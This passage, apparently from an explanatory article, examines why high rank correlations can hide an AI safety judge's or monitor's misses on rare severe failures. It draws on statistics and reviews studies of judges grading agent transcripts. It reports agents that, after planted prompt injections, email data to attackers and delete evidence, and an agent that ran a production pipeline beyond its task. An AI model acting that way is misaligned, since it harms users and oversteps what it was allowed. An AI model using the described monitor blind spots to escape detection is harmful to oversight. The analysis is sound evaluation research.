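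Ties make the coefficient harder to interpret. Neslehová (2007) explains in *On rank correlation measures for non-continuous random variables* that many measures of association between continuous variables do not depend on each variable's own distribution, but that this generally fails once a distribution has jumps. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns that rho's possible range is then narrower than −1 to 1, and that its value alone may mislead.

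The effect is dramatic with a yes/no oracle and rare failures. Suppose the oracle marks a share p of cases as severe, and a scorer with continuous values ranks every severe case above every non-severe one. No scorer could separate the two groups better. To find its rho, code the oracle's verdict as 0 or 1, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The scorer's ranks, divided by n, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a standard deviation of 1/√12. The covariance between the two is p(1 − p)/2. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives

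rho = √(3p(1 − p)).

At a base rate of 0.1%, this perfect scorer has a rho of about 0.055. Rho rises to 0.17 at 1%, and is still only 0.87 at 50%. The values are low because the scorer ranks the non-severe cases against each other, while the oracle gives them all the same score.

For tau, *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) derives a ceiling of about 2p(1 − p) in the same situation, if tied pairs stay in the denominator. That is 0.002 at a base rate of 0.1%. Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, give a formula for converting this tau into an AUC:

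AUC = 0.5 + |tau| / (4p(1 − p)).

A tau of 0.002 therefore corresponds to an AUC of 1. The formula uses the absolute value of tau, so an evaluator must first check that higher scores go with greater severity. An evaluator with a yes/no oracle could report the AUC directly, since a perfect scorer has an AUC of 1 at any base rate.

Rank correlation overstates how well a scorer matches the oracle when the oracle also grades the ordinary cases, because agreement on those cases can raise the coefficient. With a yes/no oracle and a continuous scorer, it understates the match. An evaluator who required a rho of 0.8 would then reject a scorer that finds every severe failure.

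If the scorer also gives only yes/no verdicts, a perfect one has a rho of 1, but false alarms lower rho quickly when severe failures are rare. The scorer in the earlier table of 10,000 responses catches 60% of severe failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other responses, yet its rho is only 0.27.

*Tau-b* is a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)).

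Kendall's tau-b is (C − D)/√((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the oracle's ranking and the scorer's. Suppose the oracle grades five responses 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, and the scorer grades them 1, 1, 1, 3 and 1. Of the ten pairs, three are concordant and one is discordant. The oracle ties three pairs and the scorer ties six, so tau-b = 2/√(7 × 4) = 0.38. Without the adjustment for ties, tau would be 2/10 = 0.2.

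The tie adjustment favors this scorer. The scorer gave the most severe response the same grade as three harmless ones, so those three pairs count as ties rather than errors. They add nothing to D and shrink the denominator. A scorer that ranked the severe response below the three harmless ones would have three more discordant pairs.

Even when scores have many ties, rare misses barely change either coefficient in a large sample. Suppose an oracle gives 90% of responses a 1, 6% a 2, 3% a 3, 0.9% a 4 and 0.1% a 5. A small judge gives the same grades, except that it gives a 1 to every response the oracle gives a 5. Rho and tau-b are both 0.993. This is a more realistic version of scorer A, since most responses are harmless and both the oracle and the judge use a five-point scale.

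If the scorer gives continuous values instead, the same oracle puts a ceiling on rho. When the grades cover shares s₁, s₂ and so on of the cases, a perfect continuous scorer has

rho = √(1 − Σs³),

which here is 0.52. A scorer that ranked all the 5s as the safest responses but was otherwise perfect would have a rho of 0.51. An evaluator who saw either value would probably call the scorer mediocre, and could not tell from the coefficient which of the two had missed every catastrophe.

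*Ties Matter* (2023) found related problems in machine translation, where researchers use Kendall's tau to compare automatic quality metrics with human ratings. In one of its examples, if ties count as part of the ordering, one metric gets 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another gets 6 wrong. Yet the first metric scores about the same as the second or worse under existing versions of tau, because they give no credit for correctly predicting a tie.

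*Ties Matter* also sorted one metric's scores into buckets of equal width, which could raise the metric's correlation considerably. This is partly because tau is undefined for a group of translations that all get the same score, so such groups drop out of the average. The same could happen in a safety evaluation that computes tau-b separately for each prompt. If a judge gives every response to a prompt a 1, tau-b is undefined for that prompt and the prompt drops out, even if the oracle gave one of the responses a 5.

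### The cases in the validation sample

A correlation depends on both the scorer and the cases it scored. Scorer A has a rho of 0.994 on all 10,000 cases but 0.46 on the 100 most severe, although it ranks those 100 cases in the same order both times.

An evaluator can raise the coefficient without improving the scorer by adding easy cases. Suppose a validation sample has 1,000 cases, 50 of them severe, and the scorer ranks those 50 as the safest but orders the rest correctly. Spearman's rho is 0.715, which might make the evaluator look more closely. If the evaluator adds 9,000 plainly harmless cases, and the scorer orders them correctly relative to each other and to the 950 ordinary cases but still ranks the 50 severe cases as the safest of all, rho rises to 0.970. Evaluators can end up with such a sample unintentionally, because most of what a deployed model produces is harmless.

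Adding severe cases has the opposite effect. If they made up half the sample, the same mistake would give a rho of −0.5, and an evaluator would reject the scorer. But the evaluator must find the severe cases without relying on the scorer, or the sample will leave out the ones the scorer misses.

A sample can also make a good scorer look bad. Any scorer makes small errors, and these change the order of the cases more when the true severities are close together. Statisticians call the resulting drop in correlation *range restriction*. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) contains an example. It compares a language-model judge with the average rating of 16 human experts on a five-point scale. The overall rank correlation was moderate to strong, but rho was not statistically significant on one dimension, how actionable the advice was. The paper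 attributes this to both the judge and the experts giving scores near the top of the scale, which left little variation to rank. A safety evaluator would have the same problem with a model whose responses almost all belong in the lowest harm grade.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how much the choice of cases can matter when the judge stays the same. He used KR-20, a reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate better responses from worse ones. Like rank correlation, KR-20 is sensitive to range restriction. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers to science questions against lists of ten elements that a complete answer should contain. He had constructed the answers himself, so he knew which elements each one contained. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts.

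KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. An evaluator who used KR-20 to measure the judge's reliability would therefore rate it almost the same as a judge that never made a mistake. Zhu then simulated sets of 210 answers. The average share of elements present was about half in every set, but the sets differed in how much their answers varied. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected quality to 0.68 when they varied most.

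A judge with a 20% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on the most varied set, about the same as the 0.451 of a judge with a 10% error rate on a less varied set. These exact numbers do not carry over to rho or tau, but the variety of the set similarly affects any measure that compares a scorer's errors with the true differences between cases.

Comparing correlations from different studies is therefore risky. The judges in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues graded different material, so differences in how varied that material was may explain some of the wide range in their correlations. Even within one study, pooling harm categories that differ in typical severity can raise the correlation, since the scorer may only have to recognise the category. Two scorers' coefficients are comparable only if both scored the same cases. Even then, the worse scorer may have the higher coefficient, as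 scorers A and B show.

Zhu made his set of answers deliberately hard. On an earlier, easier version, judges from the same model family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct totals, which left no errors to study. On the harder set, Claude Haiku 4.5 still had a Pearson correlation of 0.921, but it accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. At that rate, a judge checking for safeguards that an agent must apply before deleting files would approve about one missing safeguard in ten. The correlation does not show that nearly all the errors were in this direction, so Zhu recommends reporting the two error rates separately, overall and for each line of the checklist.

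## Whether a high correlation carries over to the extremes

Few real scorers would rank a catastrophe as the safest case. A judge that detects threats and insults will usually also rate nerve-agent instructions as somewhat dangerous. So a defender of correlation can accept that moving a handful of severe cases to the bottom of the ranking barely changes rho, but reply that real scorers rarely make such errors. On this view, a scorer that agrees closely with the oracle on thousands of ordinary cases will agree with it reasonably well on the worst ones.

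One way to test this reply is to grant its assumption about errors and work out what follows. Suppose the oracle's severities X follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer's values are

S = 0.9X + 0.436Z,

where Z is noise that follows the same bell curve and has nothing to do with X. (The number 0.436 is √(1 − 0.9²), which gives S a standard deviation of 1 as well.) Statisticians call this a bivariate normal distribution with correlation 0.9. Spearman's rho is (6/π) × arcsin(0.9/2), or 0.89, and Kendall's tau is (2/π) × arcsin(0.9), or 0.71. The scorer has no blind spot of any kind, because a catastrophe gets the same amount of noise as a cake recipe.

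Suppose the evaluator flags exactly as many cases as there are severe failures. For example, if the severe failures are the oracle's top 1%, the evaluator flags the scorer's top 1%.

| Severe failures, as a share of all cases | Recall if the scorer flags the same share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 36% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 26% |

This scorer misses more than half of the worst 0.1% of cases, even though its rho of 0.89 would satisfy most evaluators. It still does far better than chance, since a scorer unrelated to the oracle would catch only 0.1% of them. But its recall falls toward zero as failures get rarer.

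### Why the overlap shrinks

A case exactly at the severity cut u has a scorer value of 0.9u on average, which is 0.1u below an equally strict alarm threshold. For the top 0.1%, u is 3.09 and the shortfall is 0.31, or 0.7 standard deviations of the noise. For the top one in a million, u is 4.75 and the shortfall is 1.1 standard deviations. The shortfall grows as the cut rises, but the noise that could offset it stays the same size. Cases well above the cut would clear the threshold anyway, but as the cut rises, the cases beyond it cluster more tightly just above it.

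*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains the same effect with a picture. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities looks roughly like a tilted ellipse, which gets narrower as the correlation gets stronger. Because the end of the ellipse is rounded, the point furthest to the right is not the highest one.

He also gives a toy example in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, around 500 are three above it. The ten are probably close to average in conscientiousness, but some of the 500 will be two standard deviations above average in it, which makes them richer than the ten. With a scorer, noise takes the place of conscientiousness. Many more cases lie just below the severity cut than above it, and those with the most upward noise displace more severe cases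 at the top of the scorer's list.

Lewis's third explanation treats the two sets of values as vectors, with the cosine of the angle between them equal to their correlation. (He calls the cosine R-squared, but it is the correlation itself.) A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. At that correlation, a case four standard deviations above the mean on one measure is expected to be 3.6 above the mean on the other, and the gap grows in proportion to how extreme the case is.

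The limit of the shares in the table has a name, the *tail-dependence coefficient*:

χ = the limit, as p goes to 0, of P(case is in the scorer's top p | case is in the oracle's top p).

Poon, Rockinger and Tawn (2001), in *New Extreme-Value Dependence Measures and Finance Applications*, call two quantities *asymptotically dependent* if χ is above zero and *asymptotically independent* if it is zero. Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, worked out the condition for asymptotic independence. Mardia (1964) restates it as requiring that the chance of both values exceeding a limit, divided by the chance of one exceeding it, go to zero as the limit rises. The normal distribution meets this condition at every correlation below 1, so if a scorer and the oracle were jointly normal, χ would be zero even at a correlation of 0.99. Asymptotic independence is therefore much weaker than independence,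 and the ratio can fall slowly, as the table shows.

Two distributions can have the same correlation but different values of χ. Suppose severities and scores follow a bivariate Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal but produces extreme values more often and tends to produce them in both quantities at once. With a correlation of 0.9, χ is 0.63, compared with 0 for the normal. Kendall's tau is 0.71 in both cases, so an evaluator who knew only tau could not tell a scorer that keeps 63% of the extremes, however rare they get, from one that eventually keeps none. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2010) describes linear correlation as a natural measure for elliptical distributions, which include the normal and the t, but even within this family it does not determine how often extremes occur together.

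Real data include both types. Poon and colleagues studied daily returns on five national stock indices over more than 31 years. American and British returns were clearly correlated, but days on which both were extreme quickly became scarce as the threshold for "extreme" rose. German and French returns continued to move together at the extremes. Most pairs were asymptotically independent. Poon and colleagues worried that investors who assumed dependence would overestimate the risk of markets crashing together. An evaluator who made the same mistake about a scorer and an oracle would overestimate recall, which is the more dangerous error for a safety certificate.

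### How weather forecasters measure skill on rare events

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they check warnings of rare events such as extreme rainfall. They compare forecasts with events in a two-by-two table like the one for scorers and oracles, and call recall the *hit rate*. Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, points out that most summaries of such a table approach trivial values as the event gets rarer, which gives a misleading impression of the forecasts and makes good systems hard to tell from bad ones.

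Ferro's solution is to model how the table changes with rarity. If forecasters issue warnings exactly as often as the event occurs, and p is the share of occasions on which it does, then for small p

hit rate ≈ κ × p^(1/η − 1).

The parameter η is at most 1. If η equals 1, the hit rate settles at κ, which is then the tail-dependence coefficient. If η is below 1, the hit rate falls to zero, faster for smaller η. For independent quantities, η is 0.5 and κ is 1, so the hit rate is p.

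To estimate the two parameters, a forecaster ranks all occasions by the forecast and again by the outcome, and keeps those in the top share p₀ of both rankings. For each of these, the forecaster takes the less extreme of the two ranks and converts it to a logarithmic scale. The average distance beyond the cut-off on that scale is the estimate of η (capped at 1), and κ then follows from the number of occasions kept. A larger p₀ provides more data but makes the approximation worse.

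The bivariate normal scorer illustrates how this could help a safety evaluator. Its hit rates of 54% at the top 1% and 44% at the top 0.1% imply an η of about 0.92 and a κ of about 0.82. Extrapolating to one case in a million gives a hit rate of 24%, close to the true 26%. But the evaluator would need an oracle that can rank the worst cases against each other, which a scale from 1 to 5 cannot do. The extrapolation also assumes that the rarest failures are more extreme versions of the less rare ones. Ferro advises forecasters to question the model's assumptions in light of the physical processes behind the data, which is harder to do for a language model because its processes are understood much less well than those that produce rain.

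Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, wanted a single number that would stay informative for rare events. An earlier candidate, the extreme dependency score, depended on the base rate and was easy to game. It ignored false alarms, so a forecaster who issued a warning every day would get a perfect score. Their own *extremal dependence index* uses both the hit rate H and the false-positive rate F:

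EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

The extremal dependence index is 1 when the hit rate H is perfect (as long as the false alarm rate F is neither 0 nor 1) and 0 for random guessing. A symmetric version also uses 1 − H and 1 − F.

In the bivariate normal model, the EDI is 0.80 at the top 1% and 0.82 at the top one in a million, while recall drops from 54% to 26%. The EDI's stability makes it useful for comparing scorers that different teams tested at different base rates. It also means that the EDI can't replace recall in a certificate, because an evaluator can't work out the 26% recall from an EDI of 0.82 without also knowing the false-positive rate.

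### What a modest review budget repairs

So far the alarm threshold has risen along with the severity cut, which is why recall fell. Nothing forces an evaluator to do this. If the oracle can afford to read the 1.4% of cases that the scorer rates highest, the evaluator can read that many however rare the severe failures are. In the same bivariate normal model, recall then goes *up* as failures get rarer:

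| Severe failures, as a share of all cases | Recall if the scorer flags the same share | Recall if the scorer flags its top 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 36% | 99.8% |
| 0.0001% | 26% | over 99.99% |

The worst 0.1% of a million responses is 1,000 cases. A reviewer who reads the scorer's top 1,000 responses finds about 440 of them, and one who reads its top 14,000 finds about 960. At Setia and colleagues' $0.51 per record, the larger batch would cost about $7,100.

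Correlation is most useful when the noise is smooth. The severe cases that fall outside the scorer's top 0.1% are then near misses, so reading a little further down the list recovers almost all of them. The evaluator can also use the correlation to work out how far to read. At a correlation of 0.7, about the median in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, the evaluator would have to read the top 14% instead of the top 1.4% to find the same 96%. An evaluator who knew that the noise was smooth could reasonably use the correlation to choose a scorer and set the reading budget, and it would hardly matter that χ is zero.

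### Severe failures that differ in kind

This argument depends entirely on the assumption of smooth noise. Under that assumption, the scorer treats a severe failure as an ordinary failure with more of the same quality, so whatever makes it good at ranking rudeness also helps it rank catastrophes. The assumption can fail because some severe failures are unlike ordinary ones.

- Harm can be spread over several steps. An agent that copies a customer file, compresses it and uploads it to an outside server has done three unremarkable things, and a scorer that rates each action separately may give all three a low score.
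- Harm can lie in what a response leaves out, such as a fatal drug interaction missing from an otherwise correct answer about a medicine. A keyword rule has nothing to match.
- Recognising the harm can take expert knowledge that the scorer lacks. A dosing table that is wrong by a factor of ten reads just as fluently as the right one.

A cheap scorer may give such cases the same scores as harmless responses, and researchers have caught language-model judges missing both escalation and omission.

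A simple mixture model captures this. Let m be the share of severe cases that look harmless to the scorer, and suppose their scores are spread over the whole range like those of ordinary responses. The other severe cases behave as in the bivariate normal model. If the oracle reads the share b of cases that the scorer rates highest, then

recall = (1 − m) × R₀(b) + m × b,

where R₀(b) is the recall from the smooth-noise model. The second term is small because a hidden case gets into the top share b only by luck. Once b is large enough for R₀ to be close to 1, recall is close to 1 − m, and reading further adds very little.

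The next table shows the result when severe failures make up 0.1% of cases.

| Hidden share m | Spearman's rho | Recall, top 1.4% read | Recall, top 10% read | Recall, top 50% read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 86% | 91% | 95% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 100% | 0.89 | 1.4% | 10% | 50% |

Rho is the same to two decimal places in every row, so it cannot distinguish a scorer that finds nearly all severe failures from one that finds them no more often than chance.

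With smooth noise, reading 1.4% of cases instead of 0.1% raised recall from 44% to 96%. But with m at 10%, an evaluator has to read half of all cases to reach 95% recall, which defeats the purpose of a cheap scorer.

The value of m isn't known in general, and it surely differs between scorers and between kinds of harm. The study by Setia and colleagues gives some idea of how large it could be. Its transcript judge missed 31 of 66 confirmed harms, and if those 31 looked like ordinary harmless records in the transcript, m would be 47%. But some may have looked mildly suspicious, in which case a lower alarm threshold would have caught them.

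An evaluator can check for hidden cases by looking at where known severe failures fall in the scorer's ranking. Under smooth noise with a correlation of 0.9, the chance that a case from the worst 0.1% lands in the lower half of the scores is below one in a billion. A single severe failure there is enough to reject the smooth-noise model, unless the oracle made a mistake. Suppose the evaluator has 20 severe failures found without the scorer's help. If m is 10%, the chance that at least one of them lies outside the scorer's top 10% is about 85%, compared with about 0.2% under smooth noise. The evaluator can learn much more about the extremes from these 20 cases than from another 10,000 ordinary ones, provided the 20 include the kinds of failure that matter.

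### When developers optimise against the scorer

Both models assume that the responses do not depend on the scorer. This assumption fails if a developer uses the scorer to choose between responses or to train the model that produces them, because both uses favour responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Errors that were spread over the whole range then become concentrated in the responses that users see.

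Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common form of selection in which a model generates N responses to a prompt, a safety filter removes those it flags as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring of the rest. Some unsafe responses get past the filter, and the reward model may score them above the safe ones.

Their simplest example has only two possible responses. The model gives the safe one 99% of the time and the unsafe one 1% of the time. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one higher. Average errors are small because the unsafe response is rare, and they shrink towards zero as it gets rarer. But if the model writes 300 responses, there is a 95% chance that at least one is unsafe, in which case an unsafe response is selected because it has the highest score.

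This can happen even when the reward model scores safe responses higher on average. In another example, safe responses that pass the filter are 39 times as common as unsafe ones and have a true reward of 0.8, compared with 0.2. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe responses and 1.0 on the unsafe ones. About one safe response in 3.5 million therefore scores above 1.8, compared with about one unsafe response in 18. The unsafe share of selected responses rose from 2.3% with one response per prompt to 99.96% with 8,192. When the researchers picked at random from the responses that passed the filter, the unsafe share stayed near its starting level.

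Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each, Llama Guard filtered them, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark labeled the selected responses as safe or unsafe. With only one response per prompt, and so no selection, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. When the researchers used the reward model Beaver to select from 256 responses, 13.4% of the selected responses were unsafe. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same responses, filter and labels, the figure fell to 6.8%.

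The difference came entirely from the ranking. Filtering left only unsafe responses in 1.6% of cases with either reward model. In 11.7% of cases, Beaver ranked an unsafe response first even though a safe one was available, and Skywork did so in 5.3%. More selection can therefore make the outcome safer or less safe, depending on which responses the reward model ranks highest.

The experiment is limited as evidence about safety scorers because the researchers optimised against a reward model while the safety filter stayed fixed. They also had no ground truth, and the HarmBench classifier may make mistakes. Still, a developer who selects responses by a safety scorer creates the same conditions, because selection can favour responses that the scorer wrongly marks as safe. A correlation measured earlier on ordinary responses does not cover the selected ones, so an evaluator would have to compare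 the scorer with the oracle again on those.

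## What tests of language-model judges have found

Several studies in 2026 counted how often language-model judges make mistakes like these. Small judges missed a large share of severe cases. Frontier judges missed far fewer, but there were a few kinds of harm that nearly all of them missed. Few of the studies measured correlation and severe misses on the same cases, so the evidence that judges miss severe failures is better than the evidence that a high correlation hid those misses.

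### Small judges miss the most

The critical-miss rates in *When No Benchmark Exists* come close to measuring the hidden share m in the mixture model, because they count severe cases that a judge scored as harmless, with a rating of low or pass. The study used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law. One model questioned the model under test for several turns, and a judge then graded the conversation on a five-level scale from critical to pass. GPT-5 was the oracle. The scorers were four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 to 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Qwen3.5 is an open model that organisations can run on their own hardware.

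When grades of critical and high both count as severe, the smallest judge had a critical-miss rate of 44%, the figure used earlier to illustrate recall. The paper recommends neither this judge nor the next size up because both were too unreliable, but the two largest judges missed only about 10%. When GPT-5 graded the same transcripts again, it missed 4% of the cases it had first graded as severe. Because the transcripts hadn't changed, that 4% must come from GPT-5's own grading and not from randomness in the audits, which the paper suggests may explain the remaining disagreement. Even an excellent scorer would have trouble getting below 4%.

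The paper accepts the two larger judges for governance because the other 6 percentage points are small compared with the differences it reports between models. That is reasonable for comparing models, but 10% is a lot for a certificate, as the mixture model showed for a hidden share of that size.

*When No Benchmark Exists* objects to rank correlation because a judge can preserve the order of the models and still grade critical cases as less severe, but the paper does not show that any judge did so. Its full comparison of the judges reports four levels of agreement (an exact match, one grade off, a larger but non-critical error, and a critical miss) and no rank correlation. Another result gives the argument some indirect support. The two larger judges missed about a tenth of severe cases, yet their scores still separated safety-trained models from copies without the refusal behaviour, with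 an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used human labels as the oracle. The test set has 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, the benchmark whose classifier Wachi and colleagues used. Three annotators voted on whether each response was harmful, and about 270 were labeled harmful. Gao asked three small chat models for a yes-or-no verdict and compared them with the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for this one task. The last two columns below are calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

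| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Harmful responses missed | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 7 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 95 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 223 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 254 | 0.15 |

Gao's test shows that a cheap judge can miss most harmful responses, but it isn't an example of a judge having a high correlation despite such misses. The four scorers rank in the same order by correlation as by recall. About 45% of the responses were harmful, so a judge that missed them got a large part of the data wrong.

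The classifier's high recall also had a price. It flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless responses, or 16%. If it did the same in a deployment where one response in 1,000 was harmful, fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. (The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because every response in the test set answers a harmful request.)

The set-up may also explain part of the gap between the classifier and the chat models. The classifier comes from the same project as the test data, while the chat models worked from a short prompt that Gao did not tune. Gao concedes that the prompt's wording may account for some of the low recall. The chat models are also from 2024 and small even for cheap judges, so the figures of 6% and 17% are weak evidence about the judges that evaluators would choose now.

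Other tests mostly also found that larger judges do better, but an evaluator can't infer a judge's recall from its size. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of clinical agents, and larger judges beat smaller ones in both the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. But MedGemma 27B, which has medical training, did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, particularly on medication doses. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), several judges with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with people on basic quality and security tasks, but so did Qwen2.5 14B.

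The starkest failure occurred in a small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). A compact judge agreed with the author's safety-risk labels on 72% of 54 outputs but missed all 11 that the author had labelled risky. A judge that never reported any risk would have agreed on 80%. The pilot can't establish how common this failure is, because it included only 11 risky outputs and one author labelled them. The judge also graded its own outputs in a third of the cases.

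### Harms that strong judges overlook

Frontier judges rarely do this badly, but they can share a blind spot. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on records of agents that handle email, calendars and files. An attacker had planted instructions in the data the agents read. The oracle was a program that graded the worst thing each agent did, from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6. At L4 the effect reaches another person, for example through an email to the attacker. At L5 the agent gives someone new access, and at L6 it carries out an escalating chain of harmful actions. The judges graded 188 episodes, half of them harmless, from plain descriptions of the agent's actions.

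The three judges agreed closely with the program. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each error by the square of its distance in grades, was between 0.88 and 0.97. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for more than two raters, was 0.91 across the judges. Yet all three graded every L6 chain as L4.

Only three of the 188 episodes were such chains, too few to have much effect on an agreement figure. The other harmful episodes were one L5, 79 L4s and 11 L3s. A judge that matched the program on everything else would have a weighted kappa of 0.99 if it graded the three chains L4. If it graded them L0, as though nothing had happened, its kappa would still be 0.93, higher than two of the three real judges achieved. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate of the three, disagreed with the program on only five or six episodes, including the three most severe.

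The importance of this error depends on the severity cut. Each judge's recall is zero when the cut and the alarm threshold are both at L6. When both are at L4, every chain counts as caught, and an evaluator who read the flagged episodes would discover the rest of each chain. The error would do harm mainly if someone used the judges' grades to decide which incidents to escalate or to certify that nothing at L6 had occurred.

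Three chains are also too few to estimate recall. A judge that normally caught 60% of such chains would miss all three about 6% of the time. More importantly, the program's grade is open to dispute. The chains came from attacks in which the agent was supposed to send data to an outsider and then delete the evidence. The paper's table of tool effects lists the email as L4 and the deletion as L3, so the deletion isn't clearly an escalation. A careful human might also have given the chains an L4. The result is good evidence that a judge can agree closely with a reference grade overall and still disagree on every case at the top of the scale, but weaker evidence that frontier judges can't recognise escalation.

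Kappa and alpha measure agreement, which can differ from rank correlation. A judge that graded every harmful episode in this sample one level too low would still order the episodes perfectly, so its rho would be 1. Its weighted kappa would be 0.92. But with an alarm threshold of L4, it would flag only 4 of the 83 episodes that belong at L4 or above. An evaluator who knew about the error could correct for it by lowering the threshold one level. The real judges' grades were instead 0.01 to 0.30 levels too high on average, mostly because the judges mistook harmless messages to outsiders for attacks.

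The evidence on omissions comes from many more cases. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. The researchers paired correct notes with copies in which they had planted a single error. They removed a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202. They then tested eight versions of a judge built on one GPT-family model. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

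Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its correct twin, counting ties as half. Like AUC, this measures ranking, and 0.5 is chance. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The version that did best on omissions did slightly better on those the researchers' rubric graded as critical, scoring 0.68.

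In practice, a judge is given one note, without a correct copy to compare it with. Tested this way, the same version flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Instructing a yes-or-no judge to check for completeness raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%, so the instruction mostly made the judge flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions.

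A validation set can easily hide this kind of weakness. If omissions made up 10% of the errors in the set and additions or alterations the other 90%, the best version would order 91% of the pairs correctly overall. An evaluator who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the judge's accuracy on omissions was close to chance.

Fox and colleagues attribute the weakness to omissions leaving no text for the judge to flag. Consistent with this, detection rose to 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, when they had a model first list the facts in the conversation and then check each one against the note. This method still missed most of the notes with omissions. People may not do much better. In an earlier study of drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, but they caught about the same share of other errors.

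Two features of the experiment limit how far the finding generalizes. The eight versions answered without any intermediate reasoning, as cheap judges in production often do. When the researchers gave two of the prompts to a Gemini-family judge, whose reasoning can't be switched off, the judge detected about 20% of the omissions with one of them, at a false-alarm rate of at most 3.6%. The gap between omissions and other errors remained. The study did not test whether the gap is as wide outside medicine, for example when an agent skips a safety check before it deletes files.

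### A correlation of 0.90 and 45 catastrophes

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is the largest of these tests and relies most directly on rank correlation. The AI safety organisation took records of real coding sessions and planted failures in them, such as leaked passwords, unauthorised deletions and security holes. Sixteen models then graded 2,904 records on a scale from 1 to 10. The oracle was a more elaborate series of models that had information about the planted failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest Spearman correlation of any single judge, at 0.90, and the best judges were off by about one point on average.

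A judge can miss every catastrophe and still do well on both Spearman's rho and average error. Apollo Research recommends rho for choosing a judge, arguing that a ranking is all an evaluator needs to find, say, the worst 50 records. Finding those 50 does depend only on the ranking, but rho measures agreement across all 2,904 records, and only 45 of them had a severity of 10. A judge that ranked those 45 as the safest and ordered the rest perfectly would have a rho of 0.91, ignoring ties, which is higher than that of any single judge in the test. Giving each of the 45 a 1 instead of a 10 would raise its average error by only 0.14 points.

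Nothing suggests that any of the sixteen judges behaved like this. Opus 4.8 probably put most of the 45 near the top, but the published results don't include recall at any severity, so readers can't check this. Apollo Research warns that conclusions about the very top of the scale rest on few examples, and it plans to publish yes-or-no detection results later.

In one case that Apollo Research describes, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 a 7. Apollo Research uses an alarm threshold of 7 as an example. At that threshold,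 the judge with the best correlation would have missed this case, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apollo Research advises against using alone, would have caught it.

Averaging several judges raised the correlation to as much as 0.92, and Apollo Research recommends it. In this case, however, the recommended trio of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gives an average of exactly 6, which would not have crossed the threshold even though one judge's score did. An evaluator who cares about misses could flag a case whenever any of the three judges does, though this would also produce more false alarms.

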